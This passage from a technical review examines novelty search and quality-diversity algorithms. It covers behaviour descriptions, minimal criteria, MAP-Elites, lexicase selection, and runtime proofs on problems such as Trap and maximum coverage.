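They compared a description that gave only the robot's final position with one that gave eight positions, recorded every 50 steps of a 400-step run. If their account was right, dropping the seven earlier positions should help in mazes where those positions were only loosely correlated with the last. On the hard map the correlation was high and the two descriptions worked equally well, which suggests another reason why using 400 numbers had not hurt Lehman and Stanley's results. On the medium map the correlation was lower, and the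 single position worked better.

The star maze, Kistemaker and Whiteson's own map with many narrow corridors, didn't fit this pattern. Its average correlation was 0.55, only slightly higher than on the medium map, so the single position should have been the better description. Instead, it made the search substantially less efficient. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that many robots got stuck in the corridors, so quite different ways of driving led to nearly the same endpoint. They suggest that in this maze a robot's whole path, not just its endpoint, may affect how well its descendants can do.

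This is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the account. Because they assume, rather than measure, which robots have similar prospects, they can always explain a bad result by dropping the assumption. They say the other mazes they tried agreed with their hypothesis, and the folding tests support it well where they could calculate the prospects. But for a new task, the hypothesis gives a designer only a rough idea of which description to choose.

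### Robots that share a charger

Gomes and colleagues found the same problem with irrelevant features in a more practical task. Five simulated robots had to share one charging station that held one robot at a time, and any robot that ran out of energy died. Fitness depended mostly on how many robots survived, with a small bonus for their average energy.

Objective-based search did very well in 10 of 30 runs and failed completely in another 10. In some of the failures, the robots learned to sit almost still to save energy, which slightly raised their score but made them unlikely to find the charger. Novelty search using two numbers to describe behavior, the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots, consistently found solutions in which four or five robots survived.

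Gomes and colleagues then added the robots' average speed and average distance from the charger to the description of behavior. Fitness scores were significantly lower than with the shorter description. The search mostly varied speed and distance because that was easier than keeping robots alive, and in nearly all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived.

The one benefit of the two extra features was that they made what may be the cleverest solution more common. In this solution, a robot charges up, moves a short way off and stays nearly still until it needs to charge again. The two-number description didn't record speed, so moving slowly earned no reward in itself.

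A longer description did not hurt results in an easier task, where seven robots had to gather in one place. One description tracked the robots' average distance from their common centre, and another tracked the number of separate clusters. Combining the two doubled the length to 100 numbers but gave slightly better results than either alone. The two features were closely related, since a scattered group has many clusters and a large average distance, so the longer description added few new behaviours to explore.

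The way behaviour was described also affected how the robots gathered. Describing it by distance from the centre produced many solutions that used the arena's walls, while describing it by the number of clusters produced robots that followed one another in a line. Objective-based search rarely explored the routes along the walls, because robots that spread out to the walls score badly at first, but it still scored as well as novelty search on this task.

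### The hidden-knowledge objection

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that a good description has to group genomes by their prospects of becoming fit, so a method that is supposed to ignore fitness depends on knowledge about fitness. In general, they write, finding such a description "may be as difficult as solving the optimization problem itself". *Agent Spaces* (2021) similarly objects that exploration, diversity and the final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who chose the description.

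The usual reply is that the designer needs to know which features matter, but not which values of them are good. Kistemaker and Whiteson make this point in their introduction. In a maze, for example, writing a better fitness function requires knowing which way the robot should go, while writing a behaviour description only requires knowing that the robot's position matters. Gomes and colleagues add that the designer doesn't need to know the order in which the features must evolve either.

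Lehman and Stanley's test with fitness as the description gives a rough idea of how much this difference matters. Objective-based search and that version of novelty search both scored the robots only by their distance to the goal. Rewarding short distances solved the hard map in three or four runs out of 40, while rewarding unusual distances solved it in 11, so ignoring which values were good did help. Recording the robot's position instead of its distance raised the number to 39, so most of the improvement came from choosing a better feature.

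The charging task supports the same conclusion. The best description there used almost the same two quantities as the fitness function, so it is hard to say the search was free of the objective, even though it never favored living robots over dead ones. The star maze shows that knowing the right feature may not be enough, because the designer also has to decide whether to record it once or throughout the run.

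The objection therefore shows that novelty search needs some knowledge of the goal, but not that it needs as much as a good fitness function does. In the maze, "position matters" is a much smaller hint than a map of the route. This defense of novelty search is less convincing for tasks where nobody knows which features matter.

### Minimal criteria

A designer can also add knowledge by ruling out behaviours that are clearly useless. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, which works like ordinary novelty search except that a candidate that fails a basic test gets a novelty score of zero, however unusual it is. In the maze without outer walls, for instance, the test could require the robot to finish inside the maze.

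The idea comes from biology. Organisms live in very different ways, but all must reproduce to continue their line. Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolution therefore resembles a search for novelty among organisms that meet this one condition. They thought such conditions might help with tasks where the behaviour space is too large to search by novelty alone.

According to Gomes and colleagues, Lehman and Stanley tried the method on two maze tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than both ordinary novelty search and objective-based search. A later study found similar results on a task in which candidates competed against each other.

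The test must be neither too strict nor too loose. If no candidate passes, which can easily happen at the start of a run, they all score zero and selection is random. In the charging task, Gomes and colleagues estimated that only about 1 per cent of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials. A rule that at least one robot must survive would therefore give credit to about two candidates in their starting population of 200. Lehman and Stanley's remedy is to start the run with a genome already evolved to pass the test, which means solving part of the problem first.

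A strict test also wastes effort, because most mutations of a passing candidate may fail it. It can exclude stepping stones too. For example, a rule that robots must never move further apart would reject robots that gather by first spreading out to the walls.

Gomes and colleagues had earlier developed a progressive version, in which candidates must reach a minimum fitness that rises during the run. At first the search can explore almost freely, and it doesn't need a specially prepared starting genome. They report that this version outperformed several other evolutionary algorithms while keeping behaviour diverse. However, the objective again affects which candidates reproduce, so the search is less protected against deception.

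### Learning the description

If choosing a description is so difficult, a program might learn one instead. In *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016) did this by training on many mazes of the same kind. Their robot had ten on-off sensors and could turn left, turn right or move forward. They began with a very general description that listed how often the robot took each action for each combination of sensor readings.

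They ran novelty search with this description on the training mazes and collected the first robot and the successful robot from each run that worked. They weighted each feature by how much the successful robots differed from the average starting robot, raising these differences to a high power so that a few hundred features had most of the total weight. They then used the weighted description to run novelty search on new mazes.

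The learned description did better than the robot's final position, two general-purpose descriptions and objective-based search in all six types of maze tested. Most of these comparisons used 5,000 new mazes per type. Some types had missing outer walls, and the improvement was largest when there were also trees outside, which gave the robot many irrelevant things to sense and explore. Training on closed mazes worked best for the mazes with trees, because the successful robots had never encountered a tree and the learned description ignored trees entirely.

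The hidden knowledge is easy to see in the feature weights. Eight of the ten most heavily weighted features were actions that help solve deceptive mazes by going against the obvious direction. The program had learned from successful robots which features mattered, but it did not reward any particular value of those features. This fits the usual reply to the objection well.

But it also requires somebody to have solved similar tasks already. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that on a single hard task, the starting description may be so unsuitable that no run succeeds and there is nothing to learn from. They suggest that training on easier tasks can help, and their own results with simpler mazes support this. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, avoided training tasks by weighting features by how closely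 they were related to fitness during the run, so the knowledge comes directly from the fitness function.

Other methods learn without examples of success. Many use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. The compressed numbers become the behaviour description. According to *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025), the descriptions in AURORA, an early method of this type, change whenever the network retrains, so AURORA takes every solution out of the archive and adds it again under its new description.

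Paolo, Coninx and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*, describe STAX, a program that uses an autoencoder for tasks in which a robot seldom receives any reward. STAX trains the autoencoder on observations from the robots the search has produced, retraining it less often as the learned description of behaviour stabilises. It favours robots whose compressed observations are far from those of others. It also favours robots whose observations the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, since a large error suggests that similar observations were rare in its training data. In their tests on three tasks, STAX performed about as well as existing methods while needing much less information about the task.

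Learning the features removes the need to choose them by hand, but doesn't ensure that they are relevant. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct what the robot observes, and large differences in the observations may have nothing to do with the goal. Paolo and colleagues also note that one rewarding region in a hand-made behaviour space can become several separate regions in a learned one. For this reason, once STAX finds a reward, it searches locally for better solutions without using the behaviour description.

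Researchers have continued to reduce the amount of hand-made knowledge, mainly in quality diversity, a family of algorithms that look for many different behaviours and the best candidate for each. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) presents a method that learns its behaviour space without prior knowledge of the task or the environment. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) record how often a controller visits each state and takes each action there, then reduce this record to the few dimensions that best separate controllers by their behaviour. This produced diverse controllers in several simulated control tasks without any hand-made description. Such diversity is useful to someone who wants a collection of behaviours, but Kistemaker and Whiteson's irrelevant points are still a warning for anyone with one particular goal, because a feature can vary a great deal without affecting whether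 the search succeeds.

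## Stronger competitors: better objective-based methods and mixed rewards

Most of the experiments so far compared novelty search with plain fitness, which is a weak baseline on a deceptive task. Even if Lehman and Stanley are right about deception, a designer can keep the objective. It may be enough to use it differently or to reward novelty alongside it.

### Rewarding novelty and fitness together

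The simplest mixture is a weighted sum:

F = w × fitness + (1 − w) × novelty

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the objective counts. A good value of w is hard to guess, partly because novelty scores change as the archive fills. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, adjust it during the run. For simulated hopping and walking robots, they start w at 0.8 and lower it by 0.05 whenever 15 generations pass without a better result, but never below 0.2. Their method improved fastest on three of four tasks, ahead of a search for the objective alone. However, it also passed candidates between related tasks, so the mixture may not deserve all the credit.

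Pareto selection avoids weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, and the program gives priority to candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the worked example with the wall, robot A was closer to the goal and robot B was more novel, so neither dominates the other and both survive.

J.-B. Mouret, who had replicated the original maze result, tested this kind of selection on a maze in *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization*. Rewarding both novelty and fitness took about as many iterations as rewarding novelty alone, so adding the objective did no noticeable harm in this maze. The combined reward was also better at fine-tuning the robots' behaviour, which novelty search does poorly.

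Novelty can also play a much smaller part. In *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any list of a given length. They wanted networks with as few layers and comparisons as possible. This objective is deceptive because improving a network may require temporarily making it larger or letting it sort fewer lists correctly. They ran each method ten times on each of 12 list lengths.

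When Shahrzad and colleagues treated errors, layers and comparisons as three separate objectives, the search kept useless networks, such as one with a single comparison, because no other network could beat it on size. They then blended a little of each objective into the others. In a third version, they took the best fifth of the population by these blended objectives and let the most novel half of that group reproduce. This version found the smallest networks. Adding novelty to the three unblended objectives had brought no comparable improvement in early trials, so novelty seems to have helped only after the blended objectives had removed most of the useless candidates. They did not test novelty alone.

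### Competing only with neighbours

Lehman and Stanley soon combined novelty with performance themselves. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), they evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures that had to move. They measured novelty by bodily features such as height and mass. Novelty alone would have been a poor reward, because a creature with an unusual body would score well even if it couldn't move.

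If speed is added as an ordinary second objective, an excellent ant-like creature would lose to a mediocre cheetah-like one, because an ant will never be as fast as a cheetah. Novelty search with local competition therefore has two objectives: novelty of body, and performance compared with the 15 creatures whose bodies are most similar.

This mixture produced more kinds of working creatures in a single run than global competition did, but its best creatures were less fit. Lehman and Stanley accept this tradeoff because they find a variety of well-adapted creatures more interesting than a single champion. Global competition is still better for someone who only wants the fastest creature.

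### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simpler method, which became the best-known quality diversity algorithm. MAP-Elites works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a performance score and a few features that describe behaviour, and divides the behaviour space into cells.
2. The program creates some random candidates and puts each one in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the best performance.
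3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
4. It tests the copy and finds the copy's cell. If the cell is empty or the copy outperforms the occupant, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the computing budget runs out.

In MAP-Elites, the objective determines which robot occupies a cell, but it doesn't affect which cell supplies the next parent. Suppose the cells in the worked example are squares one unit wide. Robot A, stopped at the wall at (2.5, 0), and robot B, on the detour at (0, 3), are then in different cells. A robot that ends at (2.6, 0) is closer to the goal than A and replaces it, but it can't replace B. B is also as likely as A to become a parent, despite its worse score. MAP-Elites can therefore keep a stepping stone with a poor score while still using the objective to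 improve it.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that took an eight-pixel retina as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both the left and the right. Performance was the share of correct answers over all 256 patterns. The cells grouped networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with selection for performance alone, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of evaluations.

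The best networks MAP-Elites found were better than those from all three other methods (p < 10⁻⁷), even though plain fitness selected only for network quality. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments. Random sampling also filled more of the map than local competition did, which looks odd, and they could not explain why. The advantage over plain fitness is easier to believe, because earlier work had found the task deceptive.

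They also traced where good networks came from. Parents were usually fairly close to their offspring on the map, but the full ancestry of four randomly chosen networks passed through many distant regions. In a related experiment they cite, MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell at a time. This supports the stepping-stone argument but doesn't require abandoning objectives, because each cell had one throughout.

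Later work also favours MAP-Elites when only the best result counts. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), it produced a better walker than the two other algorithms did, and *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) adds mathematical support.

### Splitting the objective into parts

Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, argue that diversity-seeking methods are usually compared unfairly with objective-based ones. The diversity-seeking method gets several numbers about each candidate, while the objective-based method gets only a total score. Adding up the parts of a score loses information about which parts a candidate did well on. A fairer comparison would use an objective-based method that pursues the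 parts separately. In a maze, for example, such a method might keep a robot that matched the goal's horizontal position even if its vertical position was far off.

Lexicase selection is one way to do this. To choose a parent, the program puts the sub-objectives in random order. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first, then the best of those on the next, and so on until one is left. If several remain after the last sub-objective, it picks one at random. It reshuffles the order for every parent, so a candidate that is excellent on one sub-objective and bad on the rest will sometimes reproduce.

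Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, tested this on deceptive tasks with no reward for novelty. In their maze, the score at each time step is the progress towards the goal:

rₜ = dₜ₋₁ − dₜ

where dₜ is the distance to the goal at step t. (The paper prints the two distances the other way round, which would reward moving away.) Added over a whole run of T steps, these scores give d₀ − d_T, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. The researchers split this total by the region of the maze where the robot made the progress or, in another version, by when it made it.

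Splitting by time can get around a dead end. Suppose one robot drives straight into a dead end and stays there, while another first moves away from the goal and then starts to approach it.

| Progress towards the goal | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in the dead end | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Robot on the detour | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

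Selection by plain fitness always picks the robot in the dead end. Lexicase selection picks it only if the first quarter comes before the second and third in the random order, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it picks the robot on the detour, although that robot gets no reward for being different.

Boldi and colleagues compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, using ten runs per method and equal numbers of evaluations. They report average scores, not the number of successful runs. In the deceptive maze, MAP-Elites and all the versions of lexicase selection that split the total into parts found a way to the goal, while lexicase selection with the single total did not. The split versions found it sooner than MAP-Elites, and splitting the total into more parts worked better.

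Their other task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit each of the 64 squares exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the first illegal move. A tour of 63 squares scores almost perfectly but may look nothing like a complete one. Splitting the score across 16 or 64 areas of the board produced longer tours than MAP-Elites found.

This is the most serious evidence against the need for a novelty reward, but the split may itself provide information about behaviour. A list of a robot's progress in 64 regions shows much of where it went. A robot can also win by making the most progress in one region, whatever it did elsewhere, which resembles competition within a cell of MAP-Elites. The knight's tour comparison may even have favoured lexicase selection, which received up to 64 numbers about which squares the knight had visited, while MAP-Elites sorted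 tours only by their final square.

Splitting by time gives the search less information because it records no positions, but it did about as well as splitting by region in the deceptive maze. Boldi and colleagues also used a maze where the aim was to reach many different places with little energy, and there the kind of split affected how well the search explored. Position therefore seems to matter when the aim is coverage, while a record of when the robot made progress can be enough to escape a dead end. With either split, the search needed more than one number per robot but no novelty score.

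### Pure novelty against a better objective

Boldi and colleagues did not test pure novelty search, but Jundt and Helmuth (2019) did, in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, on ten beginner-level programming exercises. A program's behaviour was its list of outputs on at least 100 test cases. A run succeeded if its program passed all of these and a further set of tests that the search had never used. They ran each method 100 times on each problem, but left novelty search out of one problem because they saw no clear way to measure distance between that problem's outputs.

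The table gives the number of successes on five of the problems. "Total error" is plain fitness, and the last column is a mixture described below.

| Problem | Total error, 300 generations | Novelty, 300 | Lexicase, 300 | Lexicase, 1,000 | Lexicase with novelty, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Image | 45 | 72 | 87 | 88 | 100 |
| Last Index of Zero | 4 | 1 | 29 | 30 | 51 |
| Compare String Lengths | 3 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 39 |
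| Replace Space With Newline | 15 | 0 | 58 | 77 | 77 |
| Vector Average | 14 | 0 | 43 | 78 | 62 |

Novelty search solved only two of the nine problems. It beat plain fitness on Mirror Image, where every output is true or false, but lexicase selection did better than both. Jundt and Helmuth argue that novelty search usually failed because a program with 100 text or number outputs can be new in too many ways without being any good. Their measure of novelty was also crude. For text, it recorded only whether two outputs were identical, because a finer comparison took too long to compute. A better description of the programs' behavior might have helped, although they saw no obvious candidate.

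They then gave each program a novelty score on every test case, based on how few other programs produced the same output, and shuffled these scores in with the errors. After 300 generations, the mixture did about as well as lexicase selection alone. After 1,000, it had significantly more successes on five problems and fewer on one. Lexicase selection mostly stopped finding new solutions after about 500 generations, while the mixture continued to find them. Novelty was nearly useless as the only reward on these problems, but it improved a strong objective-based method when the run was long enough.

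### Learned descriptions and recent comparisons

MAP-Elites still needs someone to choose the features. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) tested whether AURORA, which learns its features from sensor data, could find the single best solution to a deceptive task. An extended version, AURORA-XCon, trains its network to give robots with similar fitness similar features. It also periodically deletes most of its collection, keeping the best robot and a random 5 per cent of the rest, so that early failures don't permanently shape the learned features.

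Each method ran 20 times on two walking or running tasks and two mazes. The baselines included plain evolution and TD3, a reinforcement learning method that improves a controller by following estimated gradients. The diversity methods also used such gradients on every task except the small maze.

| Median best score (higher is better) | Plain evolution | TD3 | MAP-Elites, hand-picked features | AURORA | AURORA-XCon |
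|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 2,532 | 5,115 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,531 | 6,951 |
| AntMaze | −15.82 | −15.87 | −3.83 | −4.52 | −3.16 |
| Small maze | −12.11 | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mazes, the score is the negative of the remaining distance to the goal, so a robot that reaches the goal scores zero. TD3 is a stronger competitor than plain evolution, and it did about as well as the original AURORA on Walker. But it did no better than plain evolution in AntMaze, so better optimisation alone did not get the robot past the walls.

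Training the features on fitness helped with walking and running but slowed the search in the small maze. AURORA needed about 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites with hand-picked features, and AURORA-XCon needed about three times as many. This fits Lehman and Stanley's finding that describing maze robots by their fitness hides stepping stones. The choice of features also mattered for MAP-Elites. It solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations using the robot's final position, but took about 900,000 using average laser readings. Features based on bumping into walls did not work.

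Coiffard and colleagues did not run pure novelty search either. Liu and colleagues tested it on six tasks in similar mazes, running each method ten times per task. Novelty search reached the goal in 30 of the 60 runs, MAP-Elites in seven, and CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites with a more powerful way of generating candidates, in six. Novelty search had the highest success rate on every task. A new version that searched two mazes at once, steering the two searches into different regions and sharing useful candidates, succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of runs.

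The objective had little influence on this result, so the result doesn't count against it. Both MAP-Elites and novelty search described robots by their final position, and the objective was the distance from that position to the goal. Robots in the same small cell therefore had almost the same score, and the objective had little effect on which ones MAP-Elites kept. The methods differed mainly in how they explored. Novelty search favours parents at the edge of the explored area, while MAP-Elites draws parents from the whole of it. The budget may also have mattered. Under Liu and colleagues' settings, each run tested about 80,000 robots per maze, far fewer than the 200,000 evaluations that Coiffard and colleagues' MAP-Elites was given to solve its maze.

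*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) makes a comparison closer to the original question, using reinforcement learning instead of evolution. It used an automated search to find a good mixture of four general-purpose drives to reward. On one new task, the mixture beat both the task reward alone and a novelty reward, but a reward that included information about which events mattered on that task did better still. When the environment contained a reset action that was absent during the search, learning with the mixture collapsed and ended up worse than with the task reward alone. A mixed reward can therefore be tuned too closely to the environments used to find it.

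### How much of the original claim survives

The original result still holds against the kind of search it was compared with, which selects by one overall measure of progress. Such a search can do worse than one that ignores progress, and a more powerful optimiser such as TD3 can fail in the same way. Pure novelty also remains a strong method in small mazes. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) states that diversity alone is not enough when the search space is unbounded or the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour. The search space in the programming exercises is nearly unbounded.

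The advice to abandon the objective holds up less well. Mouret's robots, the sorting networks and the programming exercises all did better when the search included some pressure towards the goal, or when novelty was a minor part of an objective-based search. In all the successful methods, a candidate with a poor total score can still reproduce because it is new, is the best in its cell, or did one part of the task well. Rewarding novelty is a simple way to do this, and it may still be the most practical one for a designer who can describe behaviour but can't break the goal into useful parts.

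## Mathematical accounts of why novelty search works

The experiments don't make clear how much of novelty search's success depends on the particular mazes, networks and settings. On a very simple problem, arithmetic can show how a search that ignores the score can outperform one that follows it, and how much ignoring the score hurts when the score is a good guide.

### A trap made of bits

In a problem called Trap, a string of n bits scores one point for every zero, except that the string of all ones scores n + 1, the highest possible score. With four bits, 0111 scores 1, 0000 scores 4 and 1111 scores 5. The problem is called Trap because changing a one to a zero in any other string raises the score but leads away from the best string.

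A simple objective-based search keeps one string. At each step, it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. This search almost always reaches the string of all zeros. The only string that scores higher is all ones, so all n bits have to flip in the same step. The chance of that is (1/n)ⁿ, and the expected wait is nⁿ steps. For n = 20, this is about 10²⁶ steps, which would take more than three trillion years at a million steps a second.

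Random guessing would be much faster. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits, so it would take about a million guesses on average to find the string of all ones.

Now suppose MAP-Elites runs on the same problem with the same mutations, and the number of ones is the behaviour description. Its archive then holds at most one string for each number of ones, and every stored string is equally likely to be the next parent. Strings with equally many ones have equal scores, so the score has no effect on the search. The expected time to reach all ones has a simple upper limit:

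1. Let j be the largest number of ones in the archive so far. The archive holds at most n + 1 strings, so the chance of picking the string with j ones is at least 1/(n + 1).
2. The copy sets a new record if exactly one of the n − j zeros flips and nothing else does. The chance of this is (n − j) × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The last factor is never below 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so the chance is at least (n − j)/(en).
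3. The chance of a new record at each step is therefore at least (n − j)/(en(n + 1)), and the expected wait is at most en(n + 1)/(n − j) steps.
4. The archive never loses a record. In the worst case it starts from j = 0, and adding up the waits from j = 0 to j = n − 1 gives

en(n + 1) × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/2 + 1) = en(n + 1)Hₙ

where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 20, Hₙ is about 3.6 and the limit is about 4,100 steps.

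Bossek and Sudholt proved in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) that such an archive fills completely in time that grows no faster than n² log n, for any score and starting string. The archive succeeds on Trap because it keeps the low-scoring strings that objective-based search discards, and each of these strings is one flip from the next.

### When the score is a good guide

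If the score is just the number of ones, objective-based search no longer faces a trap, but the archive search is no faster. Objective-based search needs the same single flips as before, but it always works from its best string and doesn't have to pick that string out of an archive. The factor n + 1 therefore disappears, and the limit is enHₙ, or about 196 steps.

| Search on 20 bits | Trap | Number of ones |
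|---|---|---|
| Keep the best string | about 10²⁶ | at most 196 |
| One string per number of ones | at most 4,100 | at most 4,100 |
| Random guessing | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

By these limits, ignoring a good score makes the search take n + 1 times as long, or 21 times for 20 bits. The real ratio could be different, because both limits are upper limits. But Bossek and Sudholt proved that the archive's time on this problem grows in proportion to n² log n, so the slowdown increases as the strings get longer.

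Picking parents evenly causes some of the penalty, because most picks go to strings in the middle of the range. If the search picked only the strings with the fewest and the most ones, each half the time, the limit would be 2enHₙ, or about 391 steps. Novelty search tends to favour these strings because they have the most distant neighbours. The archive's limit may therefore be too high for novelty search, at least when a single number describes behaviour.

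In *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021), Weise, Wu and colleagues measured the penalty with a related method. Their program counts how often each score has turned up and prefers strings with rarer scores, whether those scores are high or low. Trap and the number of ones are therefore the same problem for this program, and its average time on both seems to grow only as a power of n. On the number of ones, it was slower than the same algorithms using the score directly, by a factor that approached c(n + 1), with c between 0.05 and 0.45 depending on the algorithm. An earlier paper on the method, also titled *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020), found that the average time on this problem grew roughly as n² ln n, like the archive's limit.

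The method also did well on MaxSat, a problem that wasn't designed to mislead the search. The aim in MaxSat is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, and every version that favored rare scores far outperformed every version that used only the score. However, favoring rare scores didn't help the two simpler algorithms when a wide band of strings around the target all had the same score, because the algorithms then had no way to favor the strings closer to the target. Lehman and Stanley's robots had a similar problem when the program recorded only their distance from the goal.

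Weise and colleagues point out that a designer can alternate between ordinary search and the search for rare scores, one step each. This takes at most about twice as long as the faster of the two would alone. For someone who doesn't know whether a score is deceptive, that delay is minor compared with either mistake in the table.

### Changing the description of the strings

The number of ones is an unusually good description for Trap. Strings with the same number of ones have exactly the same chance of leading to the target, which is what Kistemaker and Whiteson wanted from a description when they defined descendant fitness probability. The number of ones also has only 21 possible values, and no other string shares the target's value.

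At the other extreme, every string could count as a separate behaviour. The archive would then keep every string it found, with 1,048,576 behaviours to cover, and the search would not favour strings with many ones. From a random starting string, the target would be equally likely to turn up anywhere in the order of discovery. The search would therefore test about 524,000 different strings on average before finding it, the same as checking all the strings in random order.

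A coarser description can also slow the search. If each cell covers three consecutive counts of ones, a single mutation may have to flip three bits to reach the next cell. The same kind of calculation then gives a limit of about 24,000 steps instead of 4,100. Bossek and Sudholt show that the time to fill the archive can grow exponentially with the width of the cells.

They also warn that their result for Trap depends on the encoding. Suppose the target is ten ones followed by ten zeros, and any other string scores one point for each position where it differs from the target. This is Trap with some of the bits relabelled, so it is just as hard for objective-based search. But the target now shares its cell with the 184,755 other strings that have ten ones, and the highest-scoring of those is the target's exact opposite. Once each cell holds its highest-scoring string, the stored strings nearest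 the target are all zeros and all ones, and each differs from it in ten places. Reaching the target is then expected to take more than 10¹⁴ steps. The archive is still much faster than objective-based search, but far slower than random guessing.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The relabelled trap illustrates a general limit. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation. Any two searches that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

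A search that ignores the score tests strings in an order that doesn't depend on where the target is. If the target is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576 strings, the search must test about half of them on average. An archive sorted by the number of ones finds the string of all ones quickly, but it must be slow to find many of the strings with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros.

The theorem therefore rules out any argument that novelty is a better signal in general. If novelty search has an advantage, it comes from a match between the problem, the mutations and the behaviour description.

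The theorem doesn't imply that novelty and the objective are equally good on problems that people want to solve. In almost all possible assignments of scores to candidates, similar candidates have unrelated scores, so no search could learn anything from them. Mazes are different, because small changes to a robot often lead to nearby endpoints. The theorem also doesn't show how common deception is, which a designer would most want to know.

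The theorem doesn't apply to the search that takes 10²⁶ steps on Trap, because that search tests the same strings over and over. A search that never repeated a test would finish within 1,048,576 tests. Remembering every tested string would prevent the repeats for 20 bits, but this wouldn't work for 200.

### Proofs for MAP-Elites

Trap is artificial, but researchers have also proved results about MAP-Elites on more useful problems. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* studies maximum coverage, where the aim is to choose at most k of n sets so that together they contain as many items as possible. The MAP-Elites archive has one cell for each number of chosen sets. The paper compares MAP-Elites with an objective-based search that stores the same number of candidates but compares each new one with the worst in the whole population.

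In the proof, the archive first reaches the empty selection, by the same argument as in the bit-string example with ones and zeros exchanged. It then adds sets one at a time. At each size, some available set closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, and the expected wait to add it is at most en(n + 1) steps. After k additions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is less than 1/e. So MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage, in an expected time that grows no faster than n²(log n + k).

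The objective-based search can get stuck at a much worse solution. In one example, there are two groups of 34 and 66 points, with a link from every point in one group to every point in the other. The task is to choose 34 points that touch as many of the 2,244 links as possible. The smaller group touches all of them, while 34 points from the larger group touch only 1,156. Exchanging one of these for a point in the smaller group reduces the total to 1,155. Improving on 1,156 takes three exchanges at once, which raise the total to 1,159. In larger versions, more points have to change at once, and the expected time to get much beyond half of the best coverage grows exponentially.

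This lower bound concerns the average time, so it doesn't show that a typical run of the objective-based search would fail. The proof shows only that copies of a stuck selection have some chance of filling the whole population, and the chance it establishes shrinks roughly as 1/30ⁿ. The average is still exponential because such a run would take extraordinarily long. MAP-Elites also uses the objective here, so the result supports keeping varied candidates but not ignoring the goal.

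Stepping stones are easier to see in the shortest-path problem, which Dang, Neumann and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem*. The task is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network, and the archive has a cell for each pair of start and destination. A mutation that adds one link can turn a shortest route from A to C into a shortest route from A to D. With n places, mutation alone takes time proportional to n⁴ on the hardest networks. Also joining pairs of stored routes reduces this to at most about n to the power 3.5, or 3.25 by a more refined argument. If the program joins only routes where one ends at the start of the other, the time grows no faster than n³ log n. In *Theoretical Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms with Quality Diversity*, Dang et al. (2025) again emphasise joining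 optimal routes from different cells.

In this problem, though, every stepping stone is also one of the goals. Ordinary algorithms already solve the problem efficiently, and Dang and colleagues say they want to understand how MAP-Elites works, not to beat those algorithms.

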